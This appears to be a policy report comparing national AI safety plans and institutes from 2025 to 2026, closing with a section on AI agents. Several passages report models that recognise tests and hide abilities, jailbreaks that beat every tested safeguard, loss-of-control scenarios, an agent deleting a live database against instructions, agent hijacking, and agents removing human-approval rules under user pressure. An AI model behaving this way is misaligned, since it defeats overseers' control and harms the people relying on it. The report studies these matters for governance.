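The administration preferred voluntary standards because, as the plan puts it, "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", at either state or federal level. The plan quotes Vice President J. D. Vance, who told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that onerous rules would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse a promising technology. New companies often cannot afford the compliance departments that large ones can. In Executive Order 14365 that December, Trump also wrote of his predecessor's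 "attempt to paralyze this industry" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

The plan also argues that hospitals and other large organisations adopt AI slowly partly because they distrust it and lack clear standards for managing its risks. If that is right, good standards help to sell AI, and developers have a reason to follow them without a law. The argument is strongest when the customer bears the harm. A hospital will ask whether a diagnostic tool is reliable, but it has much less reason to ask whether a thief could copy the underlying model or whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, since other people would suffer most of the damage. The administration accepted that voluntary promises were not enough for DNA suppliers, and the plan does not explain why AI developers are different.

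In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. By then, the government's response to security problems had departed from the plan and unsettled the market, according to Whitford and Dress (2026) in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*. Even so, they judged that leaps in cyber and autonomous capabilities had made the plan's emphasis on national security look prescient.

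### What agencies had carried out by late 2026

The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations against public evidence up to 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The figures cover the whole plan, including energy and exports, and the bar for progress is fairly low. Most of the evidence is guidance, requests for information, new programmes and similar paperwork. Departments did better on tasks they could finish by publishing something than on those that needed money from Congress or agreement from companies. The 33 unverifiable items are hard to interpret because some security work is secret.

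Security was not a top priority. According to the Wilson Center, science adviser Kratsios named three priorities when he testified to the House Science Committee in January 2026: fewer obstacles for innovators, American dominance in energy, and technology exports. The six flagship programmes in GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* mainly serve research, the use of AI in government, health records, exports and data centre permits.

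**Model testing** advanced furthest. NIST reported that by March 2026 the US centre had agreements giving it access to frontier labs' models before and after release, and permission to try to break their safeguards. The centre also led a taskforce of experts from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies. The Wilson Center lists published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities that the US centre wrote with Britain's AI Security Institute. All three models are Chinese, which fits Delaney's complaint. The auditors could not see how agencies used the findings when they bought AI or protected infrastructure.

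**Evaluation guidance** was partly ready. NIST had published a draft on automated evaluations, open for comment until 31 March, and reports on the statistics of testing and on monitoring models after release. It still listed the revised Risk Management Framework as future work. The one action with a timetable was to hold twice-yearly meetings under the US centre, where agencies and researchers would share what they had learned about evaluation. For this action, NIST pointed to a public webinar series by its Information Technology Laboratory, which was not the kind of meeting the plan had asked for. The March session, on international standards, drew over 1,700 registrations.

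**To protect developers and data centres**, the government issued drafts, instructions and guidance. NIST released a first draft of a publication on threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations. A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed agencies to draw up a roadmap for high-security computing and to form security partnerships with companies. A second, NSPM-12, covered cloud security for national-security systems. In October 2026, CISA and the National Security Agency led the release of voluntary guidance urging frontier developers to harden their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models, so that models could not escape. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

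**The threat-sharing centre** developed slowly. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The centre would be the first of its kind for a technology instead of a sector, and Andersen wanted to get it right so that companies would not set up a rival. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) describes continuing talks between government and industry. Meanwhile, companies relied on each other to disclose threats voluntarily. Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the 2025 espionage campaign, which CNAS cites as a reason for closer information sharing between AI companies and government. Executive Order 14409 later led to a clearinghouse for software flaws discovered by AI, whose role partly overlaps with the centre's.

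CISA, which would handle much of this work, had lost capacity. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to inform policymakers about changing threats. Critics like Daniel served in earlier administrations, but CISA itself was trying to refill its depleted ranks. CISA was also absent from the public discussion when the White House promoted its new AI task force that autumn. In *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reported experts' warnings that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

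The public record has the least detail on research and incident response. The Wilson Center's account does not describe a new DARPA programme on interpretability or a revised CISA playbook. Either may exist, but an outsider would have no date or budget line to check against.

The plan was toughest on **biosecurity**, but the auditors found no new government-wide rule with the promised enforcement and no system for DNA suppliers to warn each other about suspicious customers. Under a 2024 framework that remained in force, laboratories with federal funding must buy from suppliers that attest to screening their orders. The plan had set out to end this reliance on attestation.

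## Plans in Britain, China and other countries, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration left the safety of frontier models largely to cooperation between federal agencies and developers. Other governments had even less leverage, except in China, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. In 2025 and 2026 these governments relied on four methods:

- **Testing institutes** examine models and publish what they find.
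- **Binding duties** oblige companies by law to manage risks.
- **Guidelines** describe good practice, which companies may ignore.
- **State-set standards** let officials define a safe product and check it before launch.

Most countries combine several approaches. Britain relies mainly on testing, South Korea on binding duties, China on state standards, and Japan, India and Australia on guidelines.

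### Britain's growth plan and the promised law

The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025. Ministers had commissioned the plan within days of winning the 2024 election, and Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote its 50 recommendations. The plan and the government's response went to Parliament as command papers, a formal way of publishing policy that creates no legal duties.

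Most of the recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in companies and public services. *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a review by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a change of tone from safety and risk to opportunity and growth. Clifford's plan, published by the UK government, still lists leadership on AI safety and flexible regulation among the "crucial prerequisites" without which it would not be credible.

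The main safety provision is in the UK government's response to Clifford's Recommendation 23, which asked ministers to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute. The government agreed. It promised to confirm the institute's funding in upcoming spending reviews and to consult on legislation to protect people from critical risks of the next generation of the most powerful models. It also intended to make the institute a statutory body, meaning one established by law. The science and technology department was responsible for delivering this by spring 2025.

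Statutory status would make the institute harder for a later minister to abolish, but would not by itself give it the right to see unreleased models. That right would depend on the powers in the legislation, which ministers did not describe.

Other recommendations dealt briefly with security and safety. The department would address the security of AI infrastructure in a strategy on computing power, and ministries would identify the AI skills their regulators lacked. Ministries would also tell regulators to stress safe innovation and ask those with significant AI work to report publicly on how they had promoted it. At a UK Parliament hearing, a committee member raised with a witness the criticism that the plan favoured innovation over effective regulation.

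### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

A month later, on 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory on the risks of frontier models. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

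Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Much of its testing did focus on security. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued when they founded the institute that developers' safety research had no common standard and that only governments had the secret knowledge needed for national-security tests. But the original remit was wider than security, and eWeek contrasts the new focus with the institute's 2023 aim of exploring "all the risks", including social harms.

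"Security" in the institute's new name mostly means national security and crime, and the announcement barely covers the protection of AI systems themselves. The institute kept model safety as part of its work. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come from the models as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether open or closed.

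Two outside organisations objected. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, saw a turn away from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focuses on the link to defence and argues that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities, so using them in national security work can threaten national security.

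The institute continued some research on social effects, including a study of AI-driven persuasion published in *Science*. The objection is stronger on bias. Kyle assigned that subject to his department's AI assurance work and its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. That support is useful, but it does not replace a public body that tests the leading models for bias before release.

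### What British testing achieved

The UK government kept its promise to fund the institute. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a January progress update, reports £240 million for the institute from the 2025 Spending Review. By then the institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models. The government was also using an £11 million innovation fund and a new measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory to build a market for assurance, in which independent firms check AI systems for a fee. The institute, the department and the National Cyber Security Centre had started a research programme on secure AI computing.

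The institute published its first trends report in December 2025. The length of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Testers also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safety rules across many kinds of request. Computer Weekly reports that finding one took minutes with earlier models and several hours with later ones. But the testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

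This was valuable public evidence. Ministers said the institute worked directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before models came into wide use. The figure of 30 models is less informative about safety, because the progress update does not specify how many tests took place before release or whether any result led a company to delay or change a model.

### Did the promised legislation come?

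In July 2025, a minister was asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. The written answer to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Clark, 2025), defended the existing reliance on sector regulators. The January 2026 progress update counts 38 of the plan's 50 actions as met but does not mention the promised law or the institute's statutory status.

Pressure for legal powers grew in the second half of 2026. In September, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. One response, reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026), was that British firms also needed to depend less on foreign technology. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government wanted to lead the world on AI rules but struggled to agree how far they should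 go and which risks they should address.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in Parliament in November 2025, would update the rules that require operators of essential services to protect their networks and report serious incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, announced that the government would explore using the bill and the wider cyber rules to cover AI. It listed loss of control, in which autonomous systems evade human oversight, among the risks. The government also promised to examine how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

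Officials committed only to "explore", "consider" or "look at" most of these measures. The government made a firmer commitment on its own defences, saying it would expand a programme in which two pilots had used frontier AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He also told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, though they had no legal duty to follow that advice.

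A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consulting industry, ministers would set out the details in secondary legislation, which they write under powers from an act of Parliament.

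Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a much more alarming account of the new clause, saying it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. The two accounts are compatible, because a clause with a narrow purpose can still grant wide powers if ministers fill in the details later. Its effect on developers would depend on regulations that ministers had yet to write.

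*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) examines whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's expertise but finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about a model's safety.

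The committee identified ten gaps, including no statutory right for the government to access models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, no mandatory incident reports and no power to restrict or halt deployment. Safeguards are also weak before a company publishes model weights, which it can never recall. Ministers had not defined what level of harm is acceptable, so the institute can measure a dangerous ability, but there is no official threshold at which someone must act.

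The committee wanted a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It acknowledged the main difficulty, which is that most leading developers are headquartered outside British jurisdiction. Britain could still set conditions for selling models in its market, but this would do little about open-weight models downloaded from abroad.

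The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the cyber bill on 24 November. Four days later the bill was still going through Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Nearly two years after the action plan, Britain was close to a cyber law with an AI clause, but did not have the frontier AI law that ministers had promised to consult on.

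### China's AI Plus policy and its safety framework

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" policy on 26 August 2025 as an opinion, a type of document that directs ministries and provincial governments but does not itself impose duties on companies. The policy mainly aims to spread the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its target is for more than 70% of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

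The security passage is shorter and has no such targets. Officials should improve the security of models, data, infrastructure and applications, and guard against opaque models, false output and discrimination. They should also build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, coordinates the whole policy. The security measures have no separate funding or deadline, much like those in the State Council's 2017 plan.

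China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. The national computer emergency response centre led the drafting under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The framework covers three groups of risk: flaws in the technology itself, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society. For each group, it recommends technical measures, such as testing and monitoring, and steps for government and industry.

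The framework lists loss of control among the risks. It describes a possible future in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires outside resources on its own, copies itself and competes with people for control. In response, it includes a principle of trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and calls for humans to keep ultimate control over AI systems. It also warns that AI could spread the knowledge needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

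Under the framework, developers and officials should grade a system's risk by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. A capable model in a power grid would get a higher grade than the same model in a small laboratory. This method is more useful than a general warning, but it does not set a level at which training must stop. The framework is also not a law, and it has no penalty for companies that ignore it.

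China's 2023 generative AI measures are binding. They require a provider whose public service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Officials can warn a company that breaks the rules, order corrections or suspend its service. A national standard on security for generative AI services took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but it guides the assessment.

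The technical document behind that standard, issued in February 2024, sets a precise test for the content a model produces. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The test covers 31 risks. Breaches of "core socialist values" are listed first, and the others include discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. Loss of control remains in the voluntary framework, so a model can pass without anyone having tested whether it would resist human control.

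Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, direct the state in general terms to support AI research, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The State Council planned a comprehensive AI law in 2023 and 2024, but the national legislature's plan for 2025 no longer listed it as a separate bill.

On 3 November 2026 the planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which a check just before public launch may miss. But the statement was a declaration of intent and imposed no new duties on companies.

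Later that month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It also raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong article *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is evidence that the concern in the 2025 framework has reached senior Party writing, but it is not a provision because it gives officials no tasks.

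### Japan, South Korea, India and Australia

All four governments now have a safety institute, but they differ over what companies must do.

| Country | Main safety body | Main duty or guideline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Duty to cooperate with government policy under the AI Promotion Act; business guidelines | None in the Act |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Risk management for very large models and high-impact AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
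| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | AI Governance Guidelines | None in the guidelines |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Guidance for AI Adoption | None in the guidance |

**Japan's** parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required the government to write a basic plan, which the cabinet adopted on 23 December. Businesses must try to use AI actively and cooperate with government policy. If AI harms people's rights, officials can investigate and give companies guidance and advice. They cannot fine a company under the Act, although privacy, copyright and criminal law still apply.

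Japan's institute belongs to a government information technology agency and writes guides to evaluating and red-teaming AI systems. The government expects guidance and concern for reputation to influence companies, and fears that strict rules would slow AI adoption in a country that is already behind. This approach may work with large Japanese firms that deal with ministries regularly, but a small foreign developer with no office in Tokyo has much less reason to follow the guidance.

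**South Korea** has the most binding general law of the four. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer high-impact AI, for example in health care, energy, hiring or lending, must manage its risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and record what they have done.

Korean law places a separate safety duty on developers of very large models, with a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold, but the Korean law requires more than reporting. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, maintain a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The law also gives Korea's safety institute a statutory basis, which Britain had promised for its own institute but not delivered.

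The penalties are modest, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly US$20,000) that applies only to certain failures. Foreign companies above a set size can be fined for not appointing a representative in South Korea. A company that neglects its safety duty would normally be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, to give companies time to prepare. Its main powers under the law in 2026 were therefore to investigate and issue orders.

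**India's** electronics and IT ministry released its AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025. The guidelines have seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", and say that a separate AI law was not needed at that stage. They list loss of control among the risks, alongside malicious use, discrimination and threats to national security. They also propose a governance group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it and a national database of AI incidents.

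The IndiaAI Safety Institute is a network of universities and research bodies, so the government can draw on many specialists without first building a large central laboratory. But the guidelines do not give it the right to demand models from developers. If an AI system causes harm, victims and regulators must rely on existing law, including information technology, consumer and criminal law.

In September 2024, **Australia** proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including testing, human control and record-keeping. The National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, instead relies on existing laws and regulators. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked where existing law was inadequate. Checking first is sensible if officials complete the check and fill the gaps,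 but the plan set no date for doing so.

Australia's plan included A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, due to start in early 2026. The institute would monitor and test new systems, advise ministers and help regulators, but the plan gave it no power to compel developers to act. Separate voluntary guidance for businesses, published in October 2025, sets out six practices, including assigning responsibility for AI, testing it and keeping human control. Australia's plan was more specific than the American action plan about who would do the safety work, when it would start and how much it would cost.

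### South Africa's withdrawn draft

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment on 25 March 2026, and the communications department published it on 10 April. Sixteen days later the minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained sources that did not exist, which AI had apparently invented. He said the false citations had damaged the draft's integrity and credibility. The department suspended four officials and appointed two law firms to handle the disciplinary process and review its policy documents.

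The draft sorted AI systems by risk, following the European Union's example, and proposed a National AI Safety Institute. It also called for a regulator to audit and certify AI, an ombudsperson to hear complaints, and an insurance fund. The fund would have compensated people when nobody could establish who was liable for harm, a problem that most of the other plans leave to the courts.

Even with accurate references, the draft would have been hard to carry out. Legal commentators criticised its unclear division of responsibilities and lack of detail on funding. It proposed seven new bodies but did not settle the legal form of several. Its roadmap scheduled the policy's completion for the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft was published. Because the draft was withdrawn, it created no institute, regulator or fund, and South Africans harmed by AI in 2026 still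 had to rely on existing law.

### The four methods compared

Testing institutes give governments information they would otherwise have to get from developers. For example, officials learned from British jailbreak tests that safeguards had improved but that none was fully reliable. An institute can also change its tests as models change, without asking Parliament for a new law. However, it may be unable to stop a danger it knows about.

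The tests are also becoming less reliable. After a meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus on research priorities. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that some models can tell when they are being tested. Such a model may hide a harmful ability or behave better than it would in normal use. Institutes also need better tests and information about how a model behaves inside the company that built it, because a legal right of access would not solve this problem.

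Binding duties apply even to developers who would refuse a request, and they protect careful companies from being undercut by rivals that spend less on safety. South Korea's law is the clearest case among these countries, and its requirement for a local representative gives officials someone to contact when the developer is foreign. The law's weakness is that a fine of US$20,000 would barely affect a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. An order from the ministry may matter more, especially if the company wants to keep doing business in South Korea.

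A duty can also apply to the wrong systems. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but a developer may produce a dangerous model with computing power below the threshold. If lawmakers use a broad term such as "high-impact", companies may not know whether the law covers them. Critics made that complaint about the Canadian government's bill, which lapsed in January 2025. South Korea uses both approaches, which reduces the chance of missing a dangerous system but gives companies more rules to interpret.

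Guidelines are quick to write and revise, and a small company can use them without hiring a legal department. Wider use of known methods would probably help. Bengio and colleagues, who include staff from the Japanese and South Korean institutes and India's IT ministry, write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but that developers need stronger incentives and accountability before they will adopt the best practices. This is the main weakness of the Japanese, Indian and Australian approach, because the companies most likely to follow guidance are often the ones that already take safety seriously.

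State-set standards can be the most exact of the four. A Chinese provider knows which questions to prepare for and what share of its answers must pass, and the regulator can keep an unapproved service off the market. No other government discussed here has a comparable general pre-launch check for chatbots. But the same officials decide what counts as safe, administer the test and supervise the companies. When the tests include political speech, a high pass rate may reflect censorship as well as protection from harm. Independent researchers also have little opportunity to challenge the result.

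Open-weight models are a problem for all four methods. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models, and users can remove many of their safeguards after downloading them. A test before release can still inform the decision to publish the weights, and a law can forbid a local company from publishing them, but neither can recall copies already in circulation.

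Testing and binding duties work best together. Officials can use tests to learn what a model can do, and a duty can require the developer to submit to the test and act on the result. The British committee asked for roughly this combination. South Korea has binding duties but weak penalties, while Britain has a stronger testing record but no comparable duty. China can compel companies, but its published pass marks concern the content of a model's answers more than the dangerous abilities described in its own framework.

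The table applies the five questions to the main provisions. Money and measures of success are the most common gaps.

| Provision | Who acts? | By when? | With what money? | Under what legal force? | How will anyone measure success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: frontier AI legislation | Science and technology department | Consultation due spring 2025; no law by November 2026 | No sum | None until Parliament passes it | No measure |
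| Britain: model testing | AI Security Institute | Continuing | £240 million | Voluntary for developers | Models tested: 30 by January 2026, with no target |
| China: AI Plus security measures | Ministries and provinces, coordinated by the planning agency | No security deadline | No sum | Directs officials | No security target |
| China: Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Developers, providers, users and officials | No date | No sum | Voluntary | Risk grades, with no target |
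| China: generative AI assessment | Providers and the internet regulator | Before public launch | No sum | Binding on covered services | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | AI headquarters and businesses | In force since September 2025 | No sum in the Act | Duty to cooperate, without a fine | No safety target |
| South Korea: large-model safety duty | Developers and science ministry | In force since January 2026 | Developers bear their own costs | Binding; fine possible after an ignored order | Results sent to the ministry, with no pass mark |
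| India: AI Governance Guidelines | Proposed governance group, ministries and companies | Short, medium and long term | No sum in the guidelines | Voluntary | No safety target |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Early 2026 | A$29.9 million | No power to compel developers | No safety target |
| South Africa: draft AI policy | Seven proposed bodies | Three-year roadmap | No clear funding | None; withdrawn in April 2026 | No measure in force |

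## AI agents enter the plans, 2026

Most safety provisions in the plans of 2025 concern what a model writes in answer to questions. China's pre-launch test, for example, measures how many of a model's answers are acceptable. An agent could pass such a test and still destroy a company's records. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood) describes how an agent from the startup Replit deleted an entire live database in July 2025, although its user had told it not to.

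Earlier plans mentioned agents mainly as products to adopt. China's, for example, set a target for the spread of smart devices and agents by 2027. In 2026, officials in several countries began writing about what agents might do wrong.

### Why rules for chatbots fit agents poorly

An AI agent can act as well as answer, so the damage it can do depends on which systems it can reach and whether it is allowed to change them or only read them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls this the agent's action-space. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates action-space from autonomy, the degree to which an agent decides its own steps. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk and an agent that sends them may run on the same model, so a rule about the model treats both agents alike.

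*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic system as a model, a harness and an environment, written S = (M, H, E). The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and carries out or blocks its requests. The environment might be a company's files. A change to any of the three can change the risk. For example, a model without permission to write to a file cannot falsify it, even if someone persuades it to try.

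Lawmakers often rely on human oversight as a safeguard, but it works badly because agents act so quickly. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, had to run to her desktop computer to stop an agent that was deleting her whole inbox, according to Crovitz and colleagues. Requiring a person to approve every step doesn't solve the problem either. IMDA warns that reviewers get tired of alerts and develop automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has been right before.

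Attackers can also hijack agents through material the agents read. Rules for chatbots mostly deal with users who ask for something harmful, but in a hijacking the user is innocent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that developers may never be able to remove this weakness entirely, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Attackers can also use add-ons that extend an agent's abilities. In February 2026 a security firm examined about 10,700 add-ons on one open marketplace and found 824 that were malicious or unauthorised. Hijacking an AI tool was one step in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026.

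When an agent passes part of a job to other agents, a mistake or a hidden instruction gets passed on too. In IMDA's example, one made-up inventory figure leads to orders for far too much or too little stock. Delegation also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Moltbook, a social network for agents that appeared in January 2026, soon had 1.5 million agent accounts. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that only about 17,000 people were behind them, an average of nearly ninety agents each.

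Companies also divide up the work of building an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that lets businesses build their own agents on OpenAI's models. These businesses cannot inspect the underlying model, and they may use their agents in ways that HubSpot cannot foresee. A rule that places all duties on the model's developer would not cover the permissions that the customer chose.

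### What developers disclose about their agents

Staufer and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Each product had to be publicly available, work with little supervision and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own. The researchers used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each agent, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries.

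| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 4 |

The researchers found third-party tests for only three agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents had a safety report on the agent itself, not just on its underlying model. Business products had the most gaps, with about two-thirds of their safety fields empty. Their developers tend to offer data security certificates, which give a buyer little idea of how the agent will handle a forged invoice.

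These numbers measure disclosure. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and published nothing, and Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own. Developers of only four agents sent substantive comments. The index is also a year old, and new products have appeared since. Still, voluntary standards work partly by letting customers choose the safer product, which they cannot do when most developers publish no results.

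Security researchers had documented hijacking weaknesses in two of the five browser agents in the index. Success rates are harder to find and soon go out of date. In experiments that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in January 2025, the strongest new attack hijacked an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest attack already known. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to current agents. The gap between the two rates still matters to anyone writing a test into a standard, because an agent may resist every attack in the test and fail against a new one.

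*Boiling the Frog* measures a different weakness, vulnerability to gradual pressure from a user. Bisconti and colleagues placed nine models in a simulated office where they could list, read and write files. Of the 157 scenarios, 22 are harmless controls. In a typical risky scenario, the user first asks for routine edits, then mentions a deadline, and then asks for a change that makes a file unsafe, such as removing the human approval requirement from a company's software release policy. Another model then judges the file without considering what the agent said about it.

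The agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of the judged cases. Across models, the rate ranged from 20.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 92.9% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The rate was 93.3% in loss-of-control scenarios, where the request weakened human supervision of AI. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that such requests look like ordinary office work, so a model may not recognise them as dangerous. They conclude that a company should never keep its approval rules in a file that the agent can edit.

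### Singapore's framework

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched IMDA's framework for AI agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry, MDDI, called it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies had commented.

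IMDA recommends giving every agent its own **identity**, which other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should tie each identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keep all identities in one central system to avoid losing track of old agents. Its records should also show whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA admits that current identity systems handle this poorly, because they are designed for one person with fixed rights, while an agent may serve several people or create further agents.

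An agent's **permissions** should cover only the tools and data it needs, expire with the task or session, and not pass to another agent. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA also prefers limits that the agent cannot ignore. Blocking an agent from calling a tool is a stronger limit than instructing the model not to use it.

**Human approval** should be required before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments, and when an agent behaves unusually. Organisations can also set thresholds, like the furniture maker's €10,000 limit on transfers. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear, and suggests that reviewers give written reasons in high-risk cases. It also suggests monitoring how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond,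 since an employee who approves every transfer within two seconds is probably not reading the requests.

IMDA wants agents' actions, decisions and interactions logged so that people can monitor the agents and trace faults. On liability, it says organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and advises them to settle duties with suppliers by contract. This leaves open who pays when the model's developer, the platform and the customer are each partly at fault. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

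One company example in the framework is Dayos, a Singapore software firm. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. This works well for a helpdesk, where most errors are easy to reverse. A business that mainly makes payments would have far fewer tasks that an agent could do alone.

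### Washington's strategy and its request for advice

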